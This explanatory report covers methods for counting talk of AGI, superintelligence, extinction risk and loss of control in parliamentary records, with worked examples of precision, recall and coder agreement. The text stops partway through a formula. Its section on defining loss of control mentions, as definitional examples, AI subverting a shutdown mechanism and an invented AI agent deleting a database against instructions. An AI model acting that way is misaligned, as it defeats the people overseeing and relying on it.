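# Counting mentions of AGI and AI extinction risk in parliamentary records

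## What parliamentary records contain and how words in them are counted

Most national parliaments publish an official text of what their members say. The US Congressional Record and the UK's Hansard can both be searched online for free. Researchers, journalists and campaigners use these records to find out how often legislators talk about a subject, and some now search them for talk of AI that exceeds human abilities, escapes human control or wipes out humanity. The basic method is to choose some words, count how often they appear, and plot the counts over time. It is harder to know what went into the text and what the counts measure.

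This report uses "AGI and extinction language" as the name for four groups of terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary and a speaker may use the term without defining it. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Most long-running counts track the phrase "artificial intelligence", which also appears in speeches about hospital scanners and homework chatbots, so readers need to know which words were counted to interpret a figure.

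### The Congressional Record and US hearings

The Congressional Record appears each day Congress sits and has a House section, a Senate section, Extensions of Remarks and a Daily Digest that summarises the day. According to GovInfo's *Congressional Record*, the Government Publishing Office's online guide, the House and Senate sections mix words members spoke on the floor with words they inserted afterwards.

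Readers of the printed *Congressional Record* can usually tell spoken remarks from undelivered ones. The House prints undelivered remarks in a different typeface and the Senate puts a bullet in front of them, according to *A User's Guide to the Congressional Record* (Amer 2008). But with unanimous consent the Senate prints undelivered remarks as if the senator had spoken them, and plain-text downloads don't preserve the House's typeface. House members also have five legislative days to "revise and extend" their remarks on a bill, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Extensions General Leave*. Most undelivered House material, much of it tributes to constituents, appears in the Extensions section, which limits each statement to two printed pages.

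The Record also contains text that is not part of any speech. It lists the measures that members introduce, prints the full text of some Senate bills, and includes presidential messages and petitions from state governments. A bill with "artificial intelligence" in its title can therefore produce hits on a day when no member mentions the subject.

The Record also comes in two editions. The permanent "bound" edition follows the daily one years later, with new page numbers and possibly edited text (Jester 2025, *Federal Legislative History*). GovInfo holds the daily edition from 1994 and the bound edition for 1873 to 2017, so a search across both collections counts text from 1994 to 2017 twice unless duplicates are removed.

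The Record does not include the text of committee hearings, where expert witnesses testify. Hearing transcripts are published separately, most of them two months to two years later according to GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings*, and each committee decides whether its transcripts go on the site. A count of hearings made in October 2026 will therefore miss many from 2025 and 2026, and its curve will fall at the end for reasons unrelated to legislators' interest. Jester adds that subcommittees' deliberations on bills usually leave no public transcript.

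A second problem is that hearings include witnesses' words as well as legislators', so a count may include a company head saying "superintelligence" twenty times in testimony. The search tool's "member" field covers the committee members listed on the hearing, so a search for a senator's name plus a keyword can return a hearing where a witness used the word, even if the senator never said it.

### Hansard and written questions

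UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)* describes Hansard as "substantially verbatim". Its reporters cut repetitions and correct obvious mistakes. The Commons edition covers the main chamber, the second debating chamber in Westminster Hall, written ministerial statements, petitions and corrections. The Lords edition covers the chamber and Grand Committee. Committees that go through bills line by line have separate reports, and evidence to select committees (the rough equivalent of US hearings) is on each committee's web page. Most of the text from before 2010 was scanned from bound volumes and contains scanning errors.

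*Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman 2025) collects cases in which the printed text departs from what members said. In 1966 the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out words that farmers might have taken as a slur, and the Speaker had them put back. In 2008 the Speaker removed a heckled swear word that Hansard had attributed to the wrong MP. Censors cut place names and other secrets during both world wars. Feldman finds that outright deletions are rare, so they should have little effect on a count of AI terms. Routine tidying probably matters more, because a member who repeats "superintelligence" three times in quick succession may appear in print with it once. This is a reason to count speeches that mention a term rather than every occurrence of it.

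Hansard stopped carrying written answers in October 2014. A separate database, UK Parliament's *Written questions, answers and statements*, has held them since then, so a long series that uses Hansard alone loses a large category of text from that date. The Civil Service's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021) gives an average of over 300 written questions per sitting day in the Commons during the 2019–21 Parliament. MPs may submit as many as they like, and one keen MP can therefore produce a surge alone. Civil servants draft the answers, so a keyword in an answer is evidence about a government department but little evidence about any legislator. Written ministerial statements appear in both sources, and a researcher who merges the two must remove the duplicates.

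### Research collections and data feeds

Both countries run data feeds (APIs) that a program can query directly, so few researchers copy debates from web pages by hand. The Library of Congress (2023) announced feeds for the daily and bound editions of the Congressional Record. UK Parliament's *API directory* lists feeds for written questions, oral questions, committees and bills, and Hansard has its own feed.

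There are also ready-made collections, with the text already divided into speeches and labelled with names and parties. The broadest for Europe is ParlaMint, which puts debates from 29 countries and autonomous regions into one format. *ParlaMint 5.0* (2025) contains over 1.2 billion words and marks each speech with its speaker and their role, such as chair or ordinary member. Its big limitation for studying AI is that most of the collection runs from 2015 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

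*Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) built on ParlaMint to sort over 8 million speeches from 28 parliaments into 21 standard policy topics plus "Other". It used model classification, in which a large language model sorts passages by following written coding instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled a sample of 34,800 speeches for about $100, and a smaller, cheaper model learned from those labels and classified the rest. None of the 21 topics is AI, so the dataset does not directly measure discussion of AGI, but anyone who wants to go beyond keywords would use roughly this method. The team also used ParlaMint's English machine translation to search every language with one English keyword list, so a hit depends on how the software translated the phrase.

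Studies of the US Congress are less standardized in the data they use. *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates* (Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro, 2020) reviewed 61 studies, 31 of which used congressional text. Computer scientists mostly shared one small benchmark dataset, while political scientists tended to build their own from the Congressional Record, which makes their counts hard to compare.

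### A count, step by step

A researcher who wants to know how often legislators mention superintelligence first has to choose which record to search. That choice determines whether the count includes inserted text, written questions and witness testimony.

The researcher then splits the text into speech turns. A speech turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one speaker. It is the usual unit of counting, but it doesn't always correspond to a whole speech. An MP who gives way to four interventions during one speech produces five turns, and every "Order!" from the chair is also a turn unless the researcher filters chairs out.

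Search results depend on exact wording, as the Senate pages for 25 February in the Congressional Record (2026) show. Senator Bernie Sanders said that some knowledgeable people fear "superintelligent AI" could escape human control and pose "an existential threat to the human race". A search for "superintelligence" or "existential risk" misses that sentence. Searches can also return false hits, which are passages that match a keyword but are about something else. A search for "out of control", for example, finds Senator Chris Murphy describing the Department of Homeland Security a few minutes earlier, while talking about immigration enforcement. The Record's narrow columns can also hide words from a search by breaking them across lines ("ro-botics" in the Sanders speech). The researcher should rejoin broken words before searching and remove false hits afterwards.

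The last choice is what to count. In the invented example below, the word comes up in two debates in March. In the first debate, one member uses it five times in one turn and twice in another, and two colleagues use it once each. In the second, the first member uses it once more. In April, six different members use it once each, across four debates.

| What the researcher counts | March | April |
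|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the word | 10 | 6 |
| Speech turns containing it | 5 | 6 |
| Speakers who use it | 3 | 6 |
| Debates in which it comes up | 2 | 4 |
| All speech turns that month | 250 | 400 |
| Mention rate | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The count for March is 10, 5, 3 or 2, depending on the unit. The trend also depends on the unit, since occurrences fell by 40 percent from March to April while the number of speakers doubled. Speakers are probably the best unit for measuring whether an idea is spreading among legislators, because a legislator who uses the term many times is still counted only once.

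The last rows correct for how much a parliament talks. The mention rate is

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{speech turns with a keyword}}{\text{all speech turns in the same period}}$$

and in the example it falls even though more turns contain the word, because April was a busier month. Without this division a summer recess looks like a collapse of interest. Some studies divide by total words instead, which guards against differences in how long the turns are.

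Finally, the researcher plots the rate over time and tries to explain the peaks, which often have ordinary causes. *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, from the University of Helsinki, filtered British speeches from 2015 to 2022 for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,025. Over 250 of them were from 2018, when Parliament debated a report from a House of Lords committee on AI.

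### Precision, recall and agreement between coders

Two numbers describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of selected passages that are truly about the subject. Recall is the share of all passages truly about the subject that the search selects. With $TP$ for correct hits, $FP$ for false hits and $FN$ for relevant passages that the search missed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

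Say a record has 1,000 speech turns and a keyword list selects 50 of them. Thirty of those are about losing control of AI, and the list misses ten other turns on the subject because they use different words. Precision is 30/50, or 0.6, and recall is 30/40, or 0.75.

Precision is easy to check by reading the 50 hits. Recall is much harder to check because the missed turns are among the 950 that were not selected. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about one relevant turn on average. About a third of the time it would contain none, and the researcher would wrongly estimate recall at 100 percent. This problem is worst for rare subjects. Rarity also made it harder for Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues to train a classifier. Their topic "Public Lands", which includes national parks, made up only 145 of the 34,800 labelled speeches, and their first classifier scored 0.30 on it by F1, a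 measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. After they used keywords to find 779 more examples, the score rose to 0.80. Most parliaments probably discuss AI extinction even less often than national parks.

All of this assumes that people agree on which passages are "truly about the subject". To test that, researchers have two coders judge the same passages independently and compute Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

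$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. The correction matters a lot for rare subjects. If two coders read 100 passages, both say yes to 5, both say no to 85, and each alone says yes to 5 of the other 10, they agree 90 percent of the time. But each says yes to only a tenth of the passages, so they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

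Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two coders. On about 400 Croatian speeches, alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.68 between their three human coders, and from 0.60 to 0.64 between GPT-4o and the humans. They conclude that the model is as reliable as a person at this task. That seems fair for the speeches they tested, but the human standard is modest. Trained people often disagree about a speech's main topic, and a model that matches them will make choices that are wrong, or at least contestable, about as often.

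### Attention, concern and belief

People interpret a count of mentions as a sign of attention, concern or belief. Attention is how much of its limited speaking time a parliament gives to a subject. Concern means that legislators treat the subject as a problem that needs a response. Belief is what they think is true, for instance that AI could cause human extinction.

A mention rate comes closest to measuring attention, and Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues interpret their topic shares this way. But it can still mislead, because a speaker may mention a term only in passing. The Helsinki researchers found that AI was "almost a catchphrase" in 2018, and they cite an MP who listed it among new technologies, between machine learning and the internet of things. They kept only the sentences that contained the term, because the rest of the speech was so often about something else.

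Measuring concern rather than attention requires judging a speaker's stance, meaning whether they endorse a claim, reject it, ask about it or merely report it. A member who calls extinction talk a distraction adds as much to the count as one who fears extinction. Stance can be hard to judge, as the Sanders speech shows. He first attributes the fear to "some very knowledgeable people", which is a report. In the next sentence he says, arguably in his own voice, that human beings "could actually lose control over the planet". A coder who sees only the first sentence will classify it differently from one who sees both.

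Word counts are even weaker evidence of what legislators believe. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro relay a point from political scientists that people first hold opinions and then express them in speech, so the text reflects both the opinion and whatever else shaped the speech. Many other things shape speech in a parliament, including the party line, constituents, the bill under debate and the time available. A legislator may privately think AI extinction quite likely but never say so because no debate gives an opening, or because it sounds odd. A keyword search would miss this belief, though an interview or an anonymous survey might reveal it.

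## Which search terms find talk of AGI, extinction and loss of control

The six terms that a researcher counting AGI and extinction language will probably try first work badly on legislative records. They are "AGI", "superintelligence", "extinction", "existential threat", "loss of control" and "out of control". All except "superintelligence" have common meanings unrelated to AI, and legislators who fear AI often say so in other words.

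### False hits

In US tax debates, AGI means adjusted gross income, which determines who qualifies for many deductions and credits. The Congressional Record Index's *Taxation* (2025), for example, lists bills to raise the adjusted gross income limit on a deduction for performing artists. This is a particular problem in 2025 because of H.R. 1, that year's big tax bill. One of its credits shrinks as a parent's "AGI" rises above $15,000, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The version the House passed in May 2025 would also have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, so a single debate on H.R. 1 could contain both meanings. Hansard should have less of this problem, since the British tax term is "adjusted net income".

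Searches for "AGI" and "ASI" return false hits if the software ignores capital letters and word boundaries. The letters "agi" occur in "imagine" and "fragile", and "asi" occurs in "Asia" and "basic".

In parliament, "extinction" usually refers to animals and plants, and sometimes to a protest group. In a Lords debate on future generations, reprinted on the website Parallel Parliament as *Policy-making* (2019), a speaker draws "the lesson of Extinction Rebellion" for teaching civics. But the term also finds relevant speeches, as when Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked ministers in a January 2026 debate to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

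Legislators also call climate change, wars and China existential threats. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, counted mentions of existential risks in a different official record, the UN Digital Library. Of 97 mentions, 67 concerned nuclear war, leaving 30 for AI, every other specific risk and existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson conclude that the UN gives these other threats too little attention. That may be right, but a UN document can discuss a dangerous technology at length without calling it existential. The figures are better evidence that "existential" on its own is a poor search term for AI.

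A search for "existential risk" also finds mentions of a Cambridge research centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) contains the phrase because CSER and three other groups submitted written evidence on robotics and AI. In a Lords committee transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness mentions being a visiting researcher at CSER and then lists AI among several research interests. Both hits are related to the subject, but neither is an argument about extinction or comes from a legislator.

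"Out of control" may be the worst of the six terms. Senator Murphy's attack on the Department of Homeland Security, in the Congressional Record, uses it once without hyphens and twice with them, so the number of false hits depends on how the software treats punctuation. A cautious researcher would drop the term, but that would lose relevant mentions too. In a speech reprinted by Parallel Parliament, Iqbal Mohamed MP quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on an "existential threat", the textbook author Stuart Russell on losing control of machines, and a 2023 expert statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". The only risk phrase in the passage that is his own is his warning that the technology must not "get out of control".

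"Loss of control" has established technical meanings in other fields. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found the phrase in official documents about aircraft leaving their flight path, cars swerving, stolen personal data and missing radioactive material. A count that covers transport or defence committees will include these uses.

### Speeches that the terms miss

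In *Issues of the Day* (Sherman, 2023), Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, told the House of Representatives that AI might become self-aware and ambitious later this century, with risks "beyond the apocalypse to the human race". He wanted a tenth of all AI research spending to go towards preventing and monitoring for these traits, and begged his colleagues not to build Skynet, the AI that destroys most of humanity in the *Terminator* films. The speech contains none of the six search terms. A search for "AGI" that ignores case and word boundaries would find it, but only because Sherman says "imagined", which contains those letters.

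Sherman calls the subject "engineered intelligence", which covers both AI and genetically engineered minds, and he fears that one of them will become our "successor species". He says he first raised the subject 23 years before that speech. He used both phrases in the title of a conference keynote (Sherman, 2007, *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*) and submitted a statement to the House science committee under the same title (Sherman, 2019, *Engineered Intelligence*). A list of today's terms could therefore miss much of what Sherman, one of the most persistent members on this subject, has said.

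More recently, Sherman's wording has moved closer to everyone else's. In a commencement address at UCLA, he used "existential threat" alongside "engineered intelligence". In June 2026, he wrote in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* of AI that could cause "widespread loss of human oversight or control". An exact search for "loss of control" misses this too, because three words separate "of" from "control". In another amendment with the same title and date, Sherman (2026) asks for research into controlling AI's ability to develop self-awareness, ambition and self-replication. Finding that amendment requires another set of search terms.

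The question that opened Lord Fairfax's debate shows a similar gap, because it describes loss of control almost exactly but doesn't use the phrase. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

A campaigning website gives a rough idea of how common such misses are. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* includes 13 statements about dangerous AI by American politicians, counting two remarks printed together as one. The six search terms find four of them. Adding "artificial general intelligence" raises the total to seven, and adding "existential risk" raises it to eight. In the five statements still missed, one speaker says that AI may take over the human race, another refuses to vote for "skynet and the rise of the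 machines", and a third talks about recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself repeatedly). The campaigners chose and shortened the statements, so eight out of 13 is not an estimate of recall for any parliament. But these statements should be easy to find because they were chosen for their focus on the danger, and a fairly sensible list of terms still misses more than a third of them.

Searching for film references and slogans would find some of the missing speeches, but also speeches by people who think the opposite. The Courier reports that Lord Ranger of Northwood also brought up Skynet in the Lords, in a speech arguing that AI's developers needed room to innovate. "Destroy the world" would match a talk by Representative Ted Lieu, judging by the press release that Capitol Releases copied, although a press release isn't part of the legislative record. "Destroy humanity" matches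 *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, in which Lord Holmes recalls that journalists seized on a line about killer robots when a Lords committee reported on AI in 2018. All of these passages are about AI catastrophe in some sense, so they may belong in a count of attention, but someone needs to judge each speaker's stance before including them in a count of concern.

Vocabulary also changes over time. "Singularity" is an older word for the arrival of superhuman AI, the hypothetical point after which machine intelligence surpasses human understanding. In a House hearing from the Congress that began in 2025, reproduced by Congress.wiki, the speaker still pairs it with the newer term, saying "artificial general intelligence or the singularity". If legislators replace one word with the other, a count of "superintelligence" or "AGI" rises even if they discuss the idea no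 more often. A count covering many years therefore needs both old and new terms, plotted separately to show whether one is replacing another.

### Why two researchers write different lists

Thinking harder about the list of search terms helps less than one might expect. King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates, for words that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The median participant listed eight words. The group listed 149 different words, and 66 percent of them appeared on only one person's list. In a second test, about the Boston Marathon bombings, 59 percent of the words appeared on only one list, and no two people wrote the same list.

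Almost all the words were sensible, though. People are good at recognising a relevant word but bad at thinking of it unprompted. King and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which seeing more than a few items from a set makes it harder to remember the rest.

They then used each of the 43 Boston lists to select tweets, and measured how positive or negative the selected tweets were on average. Depending on the list, the public mood after the bombings looked anywhere from extremely negative to fairly positive. The participants were students, and someone who has read hundreds of AI debates would presumably do better, though King and colleagues think that even experts do very badly. Tweets are also short, so a list has fewer chances to match a tweet than to match a ten-minute speech.

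For legislatures, the link between wording and opinion matters most. King and colleagues give the example of abortion, where opponents call a procedure "partial-birth abortion" and others call it "late-term abortion". Similarly, members who have talked to AI safety groups are probably more likely to say "superintelligence" or "existential risk", while those who find such ideas silly may prefer "killer robots". Searching only for the first kind of phrase would make a parliament look more worried than it is.

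### Repairing the list

The most effective fix is a distance rule, which keeps a hit only if an AI word such as "AI" or "artificial intelligence" occurs within a set number of words of it, in the same speech turn. This removes Murphy's three hits, the protest group and most mentions of nuclear war. Both terms must be in the same turn because the Record prints the heading "ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" soon after Murphy yields the floor, and a search that runs past the end of his turn could match that heading to his hits. "Superintelligence" rarely refers to anything other than AI, so it can be exempt from the rule.

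A longer distance limit can catch more relevant speeches, but it also lets in more that mention AI and, separately, some other threat. In the passage from Mohamed's speech, "out of control" begins 37 words after the last "AI", so a limit of 50 words finds it and a limit of 30 misses it.

For "AGI", the search can require an AI word nearby and reject the hit if "adjusted gross income", "deduction" or "tax credit" is closer than the AI word. It should reject only that hit and keep the rest of the speech, or it will leave out members who criticized both the tax and the AI provisions of H.R. 1.

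Flexible search patterns can catch variant wording. For example, a pattern that allows up to four words between "lose", "loss", "evade" or "escape" and "control" finds Sherman's amendment, the MI5 quotation and Russell's warning. Patterns also need to allow for hyphens, plurals and adjectives, because an exact search for "superintelligence" misses "super-intelligent".

To find terms that nobody has thought of, King and colleagues have software suggest words and a person choose among them. The researcher first assembles a reference set of documents known to be on the subject and a larger search set that probably contains more of them. The researcher then trains one or more classifiers (programs that sort documents by their wording) to tell the sets apart. A search-set document that a classifier mistakes for a reference document probably resembles one. The software lists words that are more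 common in these lookalikes than in the rest of the search set. For example, a word that occurs in 5 of 10 lookalikes (50 percent) and 15 of 50 other documents (30 percent) makes the list. The researcher adds the good suggestions to the search and repeats the process.

For AI risk, the reference set could start with Lord Fairfax's debate and the AI safety debate that Mohamed opened in December 2025, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reprints. The search set would be every other speech that contains an AI word. These debates would mostly yield British terms from 2025 and 2026, so the reference set should also include older speeches such as Sherman's. The method also needs a researcher's input. When King and colleagues tested it on tweets about the Boston bombings with no human input, it listed "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, among the words that mark irrelevant tweets.

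Finally, someone has to read a random sample and judge relevance by a written rule that doesn't just repeat the keywords. Under CSER's instructions for screening research papers, a paper can qualify without the phrase "existential risk" if it is about a risk that is global and catastrophic in scale. CSER also plans a separate search for each risk. The same approach suits speeches, with separate searches for AGI, extinction and loss of control, so that a bad term in one search doesn't affect the others' results.

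### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A legislature's record for one year has 40,000 speech turns, and 1,000 of them contain an AI word. A turn is relevant if it discusses AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, escapes human control or threatens humanity's survival.

The naive list of six terms matches 600 turns. The researcher reads a random sample of 100 and assigns each to the term it matched.

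| Term | Turns in the sample | Relevant turns |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 20 | 3 |
| superintelligence | 2 | 2 |
| extinction | 25 | 2 |
| existential threat | 25 | 3 |
| loss of control | 4 | 1 |
| out of control | 24 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 12 |

Precision is 12/100, or 0.12. The repaired list, with the distance rule, the tax exclusion and the extra wording, selects only 130 turns. The researcher reads a random 50 of them and finds 40 relevant, so precision is 0.80.

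To estimate recall, the researcher needs a set of relevant turns identified without using either list. Relevant turns are too rare to find by sampling the whole record, so she reads a random 500 of the 1,000 turns that contain an AI word and finds 70 relevant ones. The naive list had selected 36 of these, and the repaired list had selected 52.

| | Naive list | Repaired list |
|---|---|---|
| Turns selected | 600 | 130 |
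| Precision | 12/100 = 0.12 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 36/70 = 0.51 | 52/70 = 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The repaired list improves both precision and recall, whereas most changes to a search improve one and worsen the other. The distance rule removes false hits, and the new phrases add relevant turns. The recall figure of 0.74 is still rough because it is based on only 70 relevant turns, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.83. It is probably also a little too high, because the 1,000 turns that the researcher sampled from leave out turns in which a member says only "these machines".

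Half of the turns with an AI word contained 70 relevant ones, so the year's total is about 140. The repaired list's raw count of 130 is close to that partly by luck. About 26 of the 130 are false hits, and the list misses about 36 relevant turns, so the two errors nearly cancel out, which may not happen the next year.

The naive list is even less reliable for measuring trends. About 102 of its 600 hits are about adjusted gross income. If a tax bill doubled that number the following year, the total count would rise by 17 percent even if the number of speeches about AI stayed the same.

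### What counts as loss of control

The example assumes that the researcher can tell which turns are relevant. This is difficult for loss of control, because experts define it in incompatible ways. Stix and colleagues compare several definitions. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, requires advanced AI to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A report by the think tank RAND omits that condition but requires an autonomous, general-purpose AI and potentially catastrophic consequences. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists seven alternatives, such as behaving contrary to instructions or subverting a shutdown mechanism. Any one of them is enough, and only the seventh mentions harm.

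In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause this. Chin and colleagues think such losses have long been possible.

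The table below applies four of these definitions to three passages. The first and third are invented, and the second is the MI5 warning that Lord Fairfax quoted. The verdicts are judgement calls.

| What the speaker describes | Singapore Consensus | RAND | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a firm's database against instructions, and staff restore it overnight | No | No | Yes | Yes, at a low level |
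| AI systems "may evade human oversight and control" | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| AI hiring software works as intended, but applicants can no longer get a fair hearing | No | No | No | Yes |

Depending on the definition, the same three speeches contain no clear case of loss of control, two cases, or three. Coders who haven't agreed on a definition will often disagree, and a language model's labels will be guesses if its written instructions are vague.

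The "unclear" verdicts are probably the bigger problem in practice, because legislators rarely say whether humans could regain control. Coders who apply the Singapore definition strictly will have to leave out warnings like MI5's, but if they give speakers the benefit of the doubt, they will include almost everything.

Stix and colleagues suggest sorting loss of control into three degrees instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as when humanity goes extinct. They acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact, but the scheme is useful for coding speeches because it separates a misbehaving chatbot from human extinction. Under this scheme, some extinction talk also counts as talk of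 loss of control, so a researcher who counts both needs to allow a speech both labels but count it only once in the total. Other extinction talk doesn't involve loss of control. For example, a speaker may fear that terrorists will use a perfectly obedient AI to kill everyone.

A more practical rule is to record what the speaker says. The coder marks any passage that describes AI systems operating outside human control, then notes separately what the speaker says about how capable the AI is, how much harm it does and whether people can regain control. If the speaker doesn't mention one of these, the coder writes "not stated". Anyone who prefers another of the AI-based definitions can recount from the same notes without rereading the speeches. Chin and colleagues' broader definition would still need a new search, because many of the speeches it covers don't contain the word "control".

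## The AI Index count of "artificial intelligence" and the rise after ChatGPT

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), has counted for several years how often the world's legislatures use the phrase "artificial intelligence". Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a total of 1,889 mentions in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 figure. Stanford's researchers have linked the growth to ChatGPT. They have also changed their method several times, and some of these changes affect the count more than the trends that readers want to measure.

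### How Stanford counted

An early version of the count, in Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*, covered only the US, the UK and Canada, from 2011 to 2020. Stanford and the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, searched for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but not the abbreviation "AI". For Canada, they counted remarks containing the terms rather than each occurrence.

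Leaving out "AI" avoids false matches, because "ai" means "to the" in Italian and is part of the French "j'ai" ("I have"). But the count also misses sessions in which members say only "AI", and legislators probably use the abbreviation more now that the subject is familiar.

By the time of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, the count covered 81 countries and used only one search term, "artificial intelligence". Stanford's team translated the term into each country's language and typed it into the search page of each parliament's website, usually in a section called "minutes" or "Hansard". They kept this procedure in later editions.

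The websites hold different kinds of text. In the list of databases at the end of the 2025 edition, the British link leads to Hansard and the American one to Congress.gov, which also holds bills and committee reports. Malta's leads to a database of parliamentary questions, and San Marino's to an archive of laws and decrees. China's National People's Congress doesn't publish full proceedings, so Stanford searches only the premier's annual report. Under the current rules, China can therefore have at most one mention counted a year.

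The series stops at 2024. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on mentions in legislatures and instead counts witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI (18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025). Its count of AI laws now covers only the G20 countries.

The table includes one more edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which is the source of the most dramatic figures.

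| Edition | Places covered | Search terms | Latest totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | US, UK, Canada | "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" | Separate national series to 2020 |
| 2023 | 81 | "artificial intelligence" | 1,547 (2021), 1,340 (2022) |
| 2024 | 80 | "artificial intelligence" | 1,247 (2022), 2,175 (2023) |
| 2025 | 75 | "artificial intelligence", counted once per session | 1,557 (2023), 1,889 (2024) |
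| 2026 | None | None | None |

### Why the 2023 total fell from 2,175 to 1,557

The total for 2023 is 28 percent lower in the 2025 edition than in the 2024 edition. Stanford HAI explains that it now counts all mentions in one session as a single mention. "Session" must mean something like a day's sitting, because counting once per annual session could not give any parliament a three-figure total. The 2025 edition also covers five fewer places. Stanford calls the resulting changes "minor differences", which understates the drop in the 2023 total.

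National totals suggest that the counts depend heavily on the counting rule. In the 2024 edition, the UK has 1,490 mentions from 2016 to 2023 and Spain has 886. In the 2025 edition, which adds a year, the UK has only 710 and Spain has 1,200. Spain's figure for 2024 alone is 314, so its total for the earlier years is still 886, while the UK's total fell by more than half. The most likely explanation is that Stanford had effectively been counting Spain by session in both editions, but had first counted the UK in some smaller unit, such as speeches. If so, the UK's lead in the 2024 edition was partly a result of comparing different units.

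This makes it easy to get trends wrong. Someone who compares 2,175 for 2023 from one edition with 1,889 for 2024 from the next will report a 13 percent fall, when Stanford's consistent figures show a 21 percent rise. The error is worse for the UK. It led the world with 405 mentions in 2023 by the old count, but isn't in the top three for 2024 by the new one, where Australia is third with 123. Comparing the two counts would wrongly suggest that UK mentions fell by more than two thirds in a year.

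The old figures are also still cited. The December 2025 paper *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* uses the rise from 1,247 to 2,175 as a measure of legislative attention, months after Stanford had replaced the 2,175 figure.

### How much of the 2024 rise came from Spain

Spain led the 2024 ranking with 314 mentions, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. Of the 75 places, 57 had at least one mention. Spain's figure strongly affects the worldwide trend because the country seems to have had very few mentions in 2023.

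Stanford's published totals imply roughly 54 mentions for Spain in 2023, down from 273 the year before. The 2023 edition counted 832 mentions from 2016 to 2022, and the 2024 edition counted 886 from 2016 to 2023. This estimate assumes that Stanford didn't revise Spain's earlier years between the two editions. It probably didn't revise them much, since the same subtraction for the UK and the US gives totals within ten mentions of the older ones.

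The Spanish count collapsed because Spain dissolved its parliament at the end of May 2023, held an election in July and had no new government until November. When normal business resumed in 2024, the Spanish count rose by about 260, while the total for all 75 places rose by 332. Without Spain, the total would have risen 5 percent rather than 21, from about 1,503 to about 1,575.

Dividing by the number of sessions would have corrected for most of this, but the AI Index gives only raw counts.

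Counting by session also limits how high a country can score, because a parliament that already mentions AI at every sitting can't score higher even if it spends ten times as long on the subject. Spain's figure of 314 presumably includes committee meetings, since no chamber sits that many days a year. That would give Spain a much higher maximum than a country where the search covers only the main chamber.

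### Whether ChatGPT caused the jump in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Mentions fell from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022. They then rose by 74 percent in 2023, according to the 2024 edition's figures. Stanford HAI took this as a sign that systems such as ChatGPT had caught policymakers' attention. That is plausible, but showing it would require an estimate of how much mentions would have risen without those systems.

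The usual tool is a before-and-after trend model, which statisticians call an interrupted time series:

$$y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t - 2023)D_t + e_t$$

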